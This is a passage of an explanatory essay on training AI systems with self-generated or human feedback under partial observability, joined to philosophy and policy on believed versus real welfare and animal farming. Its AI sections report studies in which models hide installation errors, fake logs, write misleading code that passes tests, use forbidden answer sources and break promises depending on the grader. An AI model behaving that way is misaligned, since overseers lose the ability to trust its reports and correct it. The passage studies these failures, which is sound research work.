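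The selfgrade models' high grades do not show that the models represented their summaries as good. Training rewarded high grades, so it made them more likely whatever the models' internal estimates were. Similarly, a student who marks her own exam can give herself full marks while knowing that half her answers are wrong. To find out whether training had also changed a model's estimates, researchers could ask it which of two summaries was better, in a setting where its answer did not affect the reward.

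Another training method comes closer to producing false beliefs. A model answers the same question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for each answer that matches it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes these majority answers as the model's internal beliefs. Performance improved at first, then fell rapidly as the majority answers became less accurate. When the researchers left out the questions on which the majority was wrong, training remained stable, so the wrong answers seem to have caused most of the decline.

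Rewards can be accurate at first even when many majority answers are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This happened because a wrong answer rarely matched a wrong majority. In another case, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. In a third, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward rose.

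Some models do not collapse this way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that a small model specialised in mathematics remained stable on mathematics problems when trained on majority answers, while a general model of the same size got worse on science questions. Rewarding the models for confidence in their own answers failed in both cases. But *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that the same measure of confidence caused no collapse, though it improved results little. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority answers can replace outside checks, and whether their errors are related across a batch of questions. Unrelated errors may largely cancel out, while shared ones keep pushing the model in the same direction.

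The shopper always prefers to believe that animals suffer less, so her errors lean that way. A majority vote instead rewards whatever answer the model already tends to give, comforting or not, so the false beliefs it produces don't come from wishful thinking.

Outside evidence can prevent the collapse, but only if it addresses the right questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that correct answers to 20% of the problems were enough when researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Methods without outside evidence could delay the collapse but could not correct a consistently wrong majority.

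## What happens when an AI system is trained on what people believe?

Outside evidence often comes from people, who can also be mistaken. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of a system's behaviour and say which they prefer. A program uses these choices to estimate how much people value each kind of behaviour, and training makes the valued behaviour more likely. But people can judge only what they think the system did. They hold the beliefs while the system acts, just as donors hold beliefs about a charity that chooses what they see.

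### From true return to perceived return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when the evaluator sees only part of the events. Let s be everything that happens during one run of a task, and let G(s) be its return, the total value of the run by her own standards. She sees only an observation o, such as a video or a log, and forms a credence B(s | o) in each course of events. The return she perceives is

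G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

where the sum covers everything she thinks may have happened. An evaluator with outcome-based utility would use the same formula, because she has to estimate what she can't see.

Lang and colleagues make the usual assumption that she prefers one run to another with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βD))

where D is the difference in return, as she perceives it, and β measures how consistently she chooses. If β is 1, for example, a difference of 3 makes her prefer the better-looking run about 95% of the time. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from her choices to the difference. If she saw everything, enough comparisons would reveal the true return, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

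The standard algorithm assumes that she sees everything. When she doesn't, it recovers the perceived return and treats it as the true one. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, training favours the policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average perceived return. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

The result resembles JGWeissman's later-estimate agent, except that the estimate is someone else's. The system can therefore have full information about the hens throughout, whereas the meat buyer had to hide the bad news from herself.

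### A hen house with one camera

In an invented example, a system looks after a flock of hens, and an inspector scores the system each morning using one camera above the feeder. On three mornings in four, all the hens are healthy, their welfare is 10 and the camera shows a crowded feeder. On the other mornings, some hens are ill and stay at the back, out of view, which leaves gaps at the feeder. The system has four options on those mornings.

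| What the system does | What the camera shows | True welfare | Perceived by a trusting inspector | Perceived by a suspicious inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the ill hens at the back | Gaps at the feeder | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves them untreated | Gaps at the feeder | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves them untreated and scatters grain under the camera to attract healthy hens | A crowded feeder | 2 | 8 | 4 |
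| Carries each ill hen to the camera and treats it there | Treatment | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When either inspector sees gaps, she thinks it equally likely that the system treated the ill hens or left them, so she perceives a welfare of 5. When the trusting inspector sees a crowded feeder, her credence that all the hens are healthy is 0.75, so she perceives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. The suspicious inspector's credence is 0.25, so she perceives 4.

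With the trusting inspector, training favours scattering grain, which improves what the camera shows but not the hens' welfare. With the suspicious one, it favours carrying the ill hens to the camera for treatment. This frightens them and lowers their welfare by 2 units compared with treating them at the back, but it proves that they were treated.

The camera shows the same thing whether or not the hens at the back are treated, so no level of trust would make training favour treating them. Lang and colleagues give a similar example with three options, in which no way of choosing between the observations would reliably lead RLHF to the best option.

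### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways that training on perceived return can go wrong. Both definitions compare a policy with the truly best one, using the average overestimate and the average underestimate of return. The overestimate is how far the perceived return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimate is how far the perceived return falls below the true return, or zero if it doesn't.

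- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger average overestimate and a higher perceived return than the best policy.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a smaller average underestimate and a lower true return than the best policy.

Scattering grain for the trusting inspector is deceptive inflation, because on mornings with ill hens it raises the perceived welfare from 5 to 8 and the overestimate from 0 to 6. Carrying the hens to the camera is overjustification, because it reduces the underestimate from 3 to 0 but lowers true welfare from 8 to 6. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work she has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

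Their main theorem concerns a policy that is best by perceived return but not truly best. If the truly best policy is not also among the best by perceived return, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

perceived return − true return = overestimate − underestimate

The favoured policy has a higher perceived return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the difference between perceived and true return is larger for it. Since this difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, the favoured policy must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate. In the hen house, the difference is −3 for treatment at the back, 6 for scattering grain with the trusting inspector, and 0 for carrying the hens to the camera.

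The condition about the truly best policy matters. Suppose the suspicious inspector assumed the system had treated the ill hens whenever she saw gaps at the feeder. Treatment at the back and neglect would then both appear to give a welfare of 8, and training could produce either. Neglect would not be deceptive inflation, because it would look no better than treatment. It would not be overjustification either, because with treatment there would be no underestimate to reduce.

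The definitions of overjustification and deceptive inflation are also broader than their names suggest, and neither requires an intention to deceive. Scattering grain meets both definitions. It counts as overjustification because it removes the underestimate and lowers true welfare, although it proves nothing about the ill hens. A large overestimate doesn't always mean that a policy is bad, because even the best available policy can look better than it is.

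### How much suspicion is enough

Lang and colleagues tested their predictions in simulations where an agent installs software and a simulated evaluator sees only the log. In one task, the agent can suppress error messages. A failed installation lowers the evaluator's utility by 5, and hiding the failure lowers it by a further r. When the log has no entry for the installation, she can't tell whether it failed or the agent never tried. The theory predicts that the agent will hide errors if her credence in a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, she has to be more than 83% sure that a missing entry means failure for the agent to do better by leaving errors visible. The simulated agents changed their behaviour exactly where the theory predicted. In a second task, where the agent could accept a penalty to produce a longer log, its behaviour matched the theory in all but four of the settings.

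The evaluator's suspicion caused a different problem when the installation had only a 10% chance of success. The best policy was not to try, but when the agent logged nothing, the evaluator was 90% sure it was hiding a failure. The agent therefore tried the installation and logged the result, because even a logged failure looked better to the evaluator than no log.

This problem does not arise if the evaluator knows exactly which policy she is judging and updates by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues prove that her average perceived return then equals the average true return, which is another instance of the martingale property. If the inspector knew that the system scattered grain whenever hens were ill, she would perceive a welfare of 8 every morning, which is the true average over healthy and unhealthy mornings. If she knew that it always treated ill hens at the back, she would perceive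 an average of 9.5, which is also the true average, and training would favour treatment.

Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. In the hen house, the inspector can understand the system she already has and still score it above a better one. The trusting inspector's credence of 0.75 is exactly right for a system that scatters grain. But if she keeps the same credences when judging other policies, scattering grain scores an average of 8 and treatment at the back only 7.25.

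Hiding information isn't always a sign of this problem. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as a person may sometimes do best by limiting what she sees. For example, the assistant's choice of what to show can convey something it knows, or she may make more mistakes when she has all the information. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can still form credences that are right on average, although she will be less certain.

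### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

If designers knew what the evaluator believed after each observation, they could try to infer her values from her scores. In the hen house, they would know that her score of 5 for gaps at the feeder is the average of her values for treatment and neglect. But the average is 5 whether she values treatment at 8 and neglect at 2 or the reverse. Even with a perfect model of her beliefs, the designers couldn't tell from this score whether she wants the system to treat ill hens or neglect them.

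Other information can settle the question. Suppose the designers know that scattering grain has no effect on welfare, and the trusting inspector once walks through the whole house on a healthy morning and scores it 10. The designers can then infer from her score of 8 for a crowded feeder that neglect with scattered grain is worth 2. Since the grain has no effect, neglect without it must also be worth 2, so treatment is worth 8.

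A change to the rewards that the evaluator attaches to individual states of the world might alter some returns but leave her expected return for every observation unchanged. No comparison could reveal such a change. Under Lang and colleagues' general condition, a correct model of her beliefs recovers the true return, apart from a constant, if and only if no such change is possible. When one is possible, other candidates for the true return also fit all the feedback, and in one of their examples some of these candidates lead to worse policies than simply maximising perceived return.

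When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Lang and colleagues also compared the standard algorithm with one that knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs in four versions of the software tasks. The standard algorithm found the best policy in none of them, while the belief-aware one found it in three. They attribute one success to luck, because several return functions still fitted the feedback. In the fourth version, the belief-aware algorithm still hid errors.

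Real evaluators don't have a credence for every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes instead that a person thinks in terms of features and judges a run by adding up the values of its features. In the hen house, the features might be health and fright. When the trusting inspector sees a crowded feeder, she expects a health of 8 and no fright, and gives a score of 8. When she sees the system carry the ill hens to the camera, she believes their health is 8 and their fright is 2, and gives a score of 6. Each unit of health is therefore worth 1 to her and each unit of fright −1. The designers can work out that treatment at the back, with a health of 8 and no fright, is worth 8 to her, although she never saw it.

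Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever the combinations of features she believes she has seen can be added and subtracted, with suitable weights, to produce the true features of every possible run. Her beliefs can be wrong as long as the designers know what they are. The designers also need to know the true features of each run, including how healthy the hens at the back are. Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the designers know her beliefs exactly, and suggest using large AI models to represent those beliefs, but don't test the suggestion.

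The evaluator can also be wrong about the future. *RLHS* (2025) deals with people who give feedback before they know how a system's help will turn out. An inspector with a camera in every corner could still misjudge a treatment if she scored it before its effects appeared.

### What the experiments support

Real evaluators reward behaviour that only looks right. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and they approved.

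The closest test with people and language models is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which compares how accurately people judged a model's work before and after ordinary RLHF. On programming tasks, the models learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed all the tests the evaluators had designed. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for. This is what deceptive inflation should look like, though the evaluators were limited more by time or skill than by what they could see. The theory can cover this case if "observation" is defined as what a person takes in, but then her beliefs are even harder to model.

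In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer questions and rewarded them according to the final outcome. Use of a forbidden source of correct answers rose from less than 1% to almost 100%. But in a role-playing task where the models could conceal mistakes or hidden motives, deception fell after training in two of the three models, from 69% to 31% in the largest. The theory predicts only that training will favour whatever looks best to the evaluator, not that deception will always increase. The question-answering result supports the part of the theory about unseen actions, but it provides little evidence about human beliefs, because the reward did not depend on a person's estimate of what had happened.

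There is less evidence for overjustification. Of these experiments, only Lang and colleagues' simulations tested whether systems give up real value to reassure a suspicious evaluator.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looks instead at the model's beliefs about its grader. The researchers gave versions of a model different beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. Early in reinforcement learning, the model broke an explicit promise 40% of the time in one condition and 24% in the other. Later in training, the gap was much larger, and the rate fell to 9% when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, showed the same pattern. Training therefore seems to have made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected the grader to reward. The experiment did not vary how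 much of the model's behaviour the grader could see, so it supports Lang and colleagues' theory only indirectly.

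## Is it a mistake to value believed welfare, and what should policy count?

The inspector in the hen house wants healthy hens, so a system that improves only what her camera shows does not give her what she wants. Niehaus argues that a donor to a distant cause is in a different position. Suppose the donor gives money to feed malnourished children and somebody steals it. His warm glow fades if he hears about the theft, but otherwise he feels as good as if the children had eaten. Niehaus calls it a "mechanical fact" that the preferences behind such a gift cannot literally have been about the children, because their lives are far outside the donor's experience.

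The example shows that the donor's feeling depends on his belief, but not that the feeling is what he wanted. Niehaus says that a payoff based on the facts would imply that the donor eventually learns them. That would be true if the payoff were a feeling, but a person can prefer one outcome to another without expecting to find out which one happens. Elliott and Isserow (2021), in *Don’t Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, imagine Alice, who cares overwhelmingly about how many puppies there are. A world with more puppies has more utility for her, even if in that world she is sad because she believes puppies have died out.

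People act on preferences like this when they write wills. A man who leaves his house to his niece will never see her move in. He may enjoy thinking about it now, and he could enjoy it just as much with a dishonest solicitor, but he still looks for an honest one. Niehaus may be right that many donors care only about what they perceive, but that is a claim about how donors behave, and it does not follow from their distance from the people they help.

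### Satisfying a desire and feeling satisfied

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, but they never meet again. The stranger later recovers, and Parfit never finds out. What he wanted has happened, but he feels no satisfaction.

Parfit uses this case to reject the theory that people benefit whenever the world matches their desires. He finds it implausible that the stranger's cure makes Parfit's own life go better. But he could still have wanted the stranger to recover, and not just to believe it, because people can want things that don't benefit them.

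He then considers what he calls the Success Theory, which counts only desires about a person's own life. In one of his examples, a parent in exile will never hear from her children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for her on the Success Theory. But if their lives go badly because of mistakes she made in raising them, she has failed at something she wanted to do with her own life, so her life is worse even though she doesn't know.

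A shopper's wish that hens in general should fare well is like the wish about the stranger, but her wish not to cause suffering herself is more like the wish to be a good parent. So according to the Success Theory, mistakenly buying eggs from a cruel farm is bad for her as well as for the hens. Parfit contrasts this with Preference-Hedonism, which counts only what a person can notice in her own mind, so that the mistake harms her only if she discovers it.

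Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, argues that a person benefits only if her desire comes true and she is aware that it has. He points out that if belief were enough, self-deception would often be the easiest way to become better off, and he calls the result "ersatz well-being". He also finds it implausible that someone could be perfectly well off while miserable in the false belief that none of her desires had come true. On his view, the shopper gains nothing by hiding bad news from herself, and nothing from a farm reform she never hears about. The hens would still gain from that reform, and she could still have wanted it for their sake.

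### The experience machine

The best-known test of whether people care about more than their own experiences is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version. Nozick asks whether you would connect to a machine that could give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace. Once inside, you would not remember connecting. Everyone else could use a machine too, so nobody would need you to stay outside and help.

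Most people say no. In a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality, and Hindriks and Douven found 71% with a shorter version. Many philosophers have taken this as decisive evidence against theories that well-being depends only on how a life feels from the inside. The encyclopedia interprets the argument as an inference to the best explanation. If most people care about reality for its own sake, perhaps it is valuable for its own sake. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well other explanations of their answers can be ruled out.

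Some respondents did not accept the story's assumptions. About a third of those who refused to connect to the machine in Weijers's survey gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. In a study by Löhr, some failure of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

Another explanation is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard reversed the story, telling people they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When their real life outside was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose to leave. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) also uses a reversed case to argue that status quo bias and dislike of risk may influence these choices.

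The prison version is weak evidence against valuing reality, because a person can value reality and value staying out of prison more. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) describes a better comparison, in which students said what a stranger should do. About 60% (75 of 124) thought he should connect to the machine when the story was neutral about the status quo, compared with about 48% (45 of 93) when it was not. The difference just missed the usual level of statistical significance, even on a one-sided test. Weijers concludes that his least biased version provides no strong evidence for or against the theories Nozick attacked.

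These surveys are about whether contact with reality is good for the person who has it. Nozick deliberately set aside what happens to everyone else. Suppose a machine offers a campaigner the experience of having closed every battery farm, while the real hens stay in their cages. She can refuse for the hens' sake, even if she thinks she would have a better life inside. Even if status quo bias explained every refusal in the surveys, people could still care about what happens to the hens.

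### Two people who avoid the same report

Suppose two shoppers, Carla and Dina, both avoid reading a report about a pig farm. Carla wants peace of mind and has no other wish about pigs, so avoiding the report gets her what she wants. Elliott and Isserow favour the view that a rational person may prefer anything, as long as her preferences are coherent. On that view, Carla isn't making a mistake. Someone might call her callous, but that is a moral criticism of what she wants.

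Dina wants pigs to suffer less. If avoiding the report leads her to buy meat she would otherwise not have bought, she fails by her own standard, however content she feels. The difference between her and Carla may show only if somebody tells them what the report said. Carla will then wish she had never heard it, while Dina will wish she had heard it sooner, and many people would probably wish both.

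Carla's defence assumes that what is good for her depends on what she wants. Parfit also describes Objective List Theories, which hold that some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. He suggests that knowledge might be among the good things and being deceived among the bad. If such a theory is right, Carla reasons correctly about how to get what she wants but is wrong about what is good for her.

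Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter in themselves. This view need not favour Carla, because a hedonist can care about everyone's experiences, including those of pigs. Suppose that avoiding the report would spare Carla 5 units of guilt but cause 20 extra units of pain on farms. An altruistic hedonist in her position would count both and read the report. She would also reject the campaigner's machine, because the caged hens have experiences too. But she would accept a comforting falsehood that harmed nobody, perhaps about a farm that closed years ago.

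In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) is drawn both to hedonism and to the view that what matters is whether individuals get what they want. He writes that he wants to actually reduce expected suffering, not just feel that he has. Either view gives him a reason to check whether his efforts work.

### When a moral question is better left alone

Someone who cares about doing the right thing can still have a reason not to learn a moral truth. Elliott and Isserow argue this about moral nihilism, the view that nothing is morally right or wrong. In their example, Alice is deciding whether to help her friend Bob carry a sofa upstairs. She wants to do the right thing and enjoys believing that she has done it, but she would help him anyway because he is her friend. An oracle that is always correct offers to tell her for free whether nihilism is true. Her credence in nihilism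 is 0.1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that helping is worth 10 to her if there are moral facts. If there are none, it is worth 6 if she still believes in them and 5 if she knows the truth, because she loses the pleasure of thinking that she did right. If she declines the offer, her expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. If she accepts, it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. She will help Bob whatever the oracle tells her, so the answer cannot improve her decision and might spoil her pleasure.

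Good news could also raise the value of helping. If becoming certain that there are moral facts raised it from 10 to 10.2, accepting would be worth 9.68, and Alice should listen to the oracle. Elliott and Isserow calculate that, with her credences, she should refuse only if the loss from bad news is more than nine times the gain from good news. In this example it is five times. They expect the real gain to be very small, because someone who is already 90% sure would get little more pleasure from certainty. But they know of no study comparing the emotions of nihilists with those of other people, and their figure of 90% is a rough estimate based on discussions with philosophy students.

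The argument works because Alice has other reasons to do what she thinks is right, whereas a meat eater often has reasons to do the opposite. If a meat eater learned that pigs matter more than she had assumed, she might buy less pork, so her ignorance can harm pigs. If she learned that nihilism was true, she might be relieved. Elliott and Isserow accept that people with very demanding moral views could gain from discovering that nothing is wrong.

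A vegetarian is more like Alice. If she will not eat meat whatever she learns, watching a film of a slaughterhouse may upset her without helping any animal. She can care about animals and still refuse to watch, unless the film would have led her to do more for them. Her refusal is a decision about which evidence to collect, which Elliott and Isserow treat separately from what she should believe given the evidence she has.

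### Three ways to count a reform

A government considering a farm reform has to decide whose gains and losses to count, and whether to count them as people believe them to be. Three possible measures can be written in Niehaus's notation: the altruist's utility as he perceives it, his utility if he knew the facts, and the beneficiary's own payoff.

They can give very different results for the meat buyer from the earlier examples, whose enjoyment is 10c − c²/2 and whose concern for animals, w, is 1. Suppose that each unit of meat costs 2 and causes 6 units of suffering, but she believes that it causes 2. A reform would raise the price to 4 and halve the suffering. She correctly expects the halving, so her estimate would fall from 2 to 1. The government could also allow a false label that convinces her that animals don't suffer, or tell her the truth, which we assume she would believe.

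| Policy | Meat she buys | Her felt utility | Her utility at the true facts | Animals' suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 18 | −6 | 36 |
| Reform | 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| False label | 8 | 32 | −16 | 48 |
| Telling her the truth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Reform and telling her the truth | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

The reform lowers her felt utility by 5.5, because she notices the higher price but never knew about most of the suffering it prevents. Her utility at the true facts rises by 8.5, and the animals suffer 21 units less.

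Economists often value things that have no market price by estimating how much people would pay for them. This shopper would pay at most 1 more per unit of meat for the reform, because she thinks it prevents 1 unit of suffering. The reform adds 2 to the price, so it fails the test. If she knew the facts, she would pay up to 3, and it would pass. The survey Treich reported suggests that real shoppers tend to make the same kind of error. If Hestermann and colleagues are right that appetite for meat can encourage denial, willingness to pay may be especially misleading among the people who eat the most meat.

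Felt utility is an even worse guide to information policy, because the false label scores highest of the five options and telling her the truth scores lowest. A government that maximised felt utility would have the same reason to mislead her as she has to mislead herself.

Using her utility at the true facts avoids this problem, but the government then has to work out what she would want if she knew more. Tomasik thinks that policy should usually count such improved preferences, but warns that different ways of improving them can give different results. For example, learning about farms might change how much she cares about animals as well as what she believes. The government would then have to decide whether to use her old level of concern or her new one.

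This measure also counts animals only as much as she cares about them. A shopper with no concern for animals would buy eight units before the reform and six after it. Her utility would fall from 32 to 18, whether officials used her beliefs or the facts, while the animals' suffering would fall from 48 to 18. By this measure, the reform would be a pure loss, even though it prevented more suffering than in the original example.

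### Counting the animals directly

The alternative is to count the animals' welfare whether or not any shopper cares about it. Espinosa and Treich do this when they base a levy on how farming affects the animals themselves. A government can also decide to count the animals' interests. McInerney's view that animal welfare is part of human welfare rules this out, but that view describes which interests economists have usually counted. An animal's interests can count even if it cannot state them. Tomasik argues that pain matters to a mouse even if the mouse cannot think that it wants the pain to stop.

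No market reveals how much a unit of a hen's suffering is worth in money, so critics can fairly ask who decides. Using willingness to pay still requires that decision but leaves it to shoppers, who value the suffering at zero if they don't care about it.

Counting animals directly raises the question of whether to count the shopper's concern for them as well. Tomasik worries about double counting if everyone's altruistic preferences enter the sum along with the welfare that those preferences are about. Suppose the government treats one unit of suffering as equal to one unit of money. The original reform then has three possible values:

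- The shopper loses 12.5 in enjoyment and money, and the animals gain 21, for a total of 8.5.
- If officials also count the fall in her guilt, from 12 to 5, the total is 15.5.
- If they count her concern at the true facts instead of her guilt, the same 21 units of suffering enter the sum twice, and the total is 29.5.

Her guilt is an unpleasant experience of her own, so an altruistic hedonist would include it. But including it brings back part of the problem with felt utility. Compared with no change, the false label raises her felt utility by 14 and the animals' suffering by 12, so the label now counts as a small improvement. Leaving out her guilt avoids that result but ignores real distress. A government could also include the guilt and ban false labels by a separate rule, which would be easier to defend if it thought people had a right not to be misled.

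### Estimates that only evidence may change

A government doesn't know the facts either, and it is uncertain whether some animals feel anything at all. Any policy that counts animal welfare therefore has to rely on credences about it.

Suppose officials have a credence of 0.2 that prawns are sentient, and that if prawns are sentient, the usual way of killing them causes 10 units of suffering per kilogram. The expected suffering is then 2 units per kilogram, so officials should require a painless method if its added cost is equivalent to 1 unit per kilogram. Officials with a credence of 0.05 would put the expected suffering at 0.5 units and would not require it. The estimate depends on who makes it, but like the current estimate of a shopper who cares about hens, it is only a guide to the animals' actual suffering.

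To keep that role, the estimate must change only in response to evidence about prawns. Research on their nervous systems could justify lowering the credence from 0.2 to 0.05. If the price of the painless method rose to 3, officials would have a good reason to stop requiring it, but not to think prawns less likely to be sentient. An auditor could look for credences that fall whenever protection becomes more expensive, much as the price test does for shoppers' beliefs.

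Officials could pass this audit and still favour the industry by choosing which studies to fund. With the painless method at its original cost of 1, they will require it unless their credence that prawns are sentient falls to 0.1. A conclusive study would remove the requirement only if prawns felt nothing. But as in the example of the prosecutor and the judge, a less thorough study could remove it more often. Suppose the study would always report "not sentient" if prawns were not sentient, and would also report it four times in nine if they were. After that report, the officials' credence would fall to 0.1, and they could drop the requirement. They would have updated correctly on an honest result, so an auditor also needs to ask why they chose that study.
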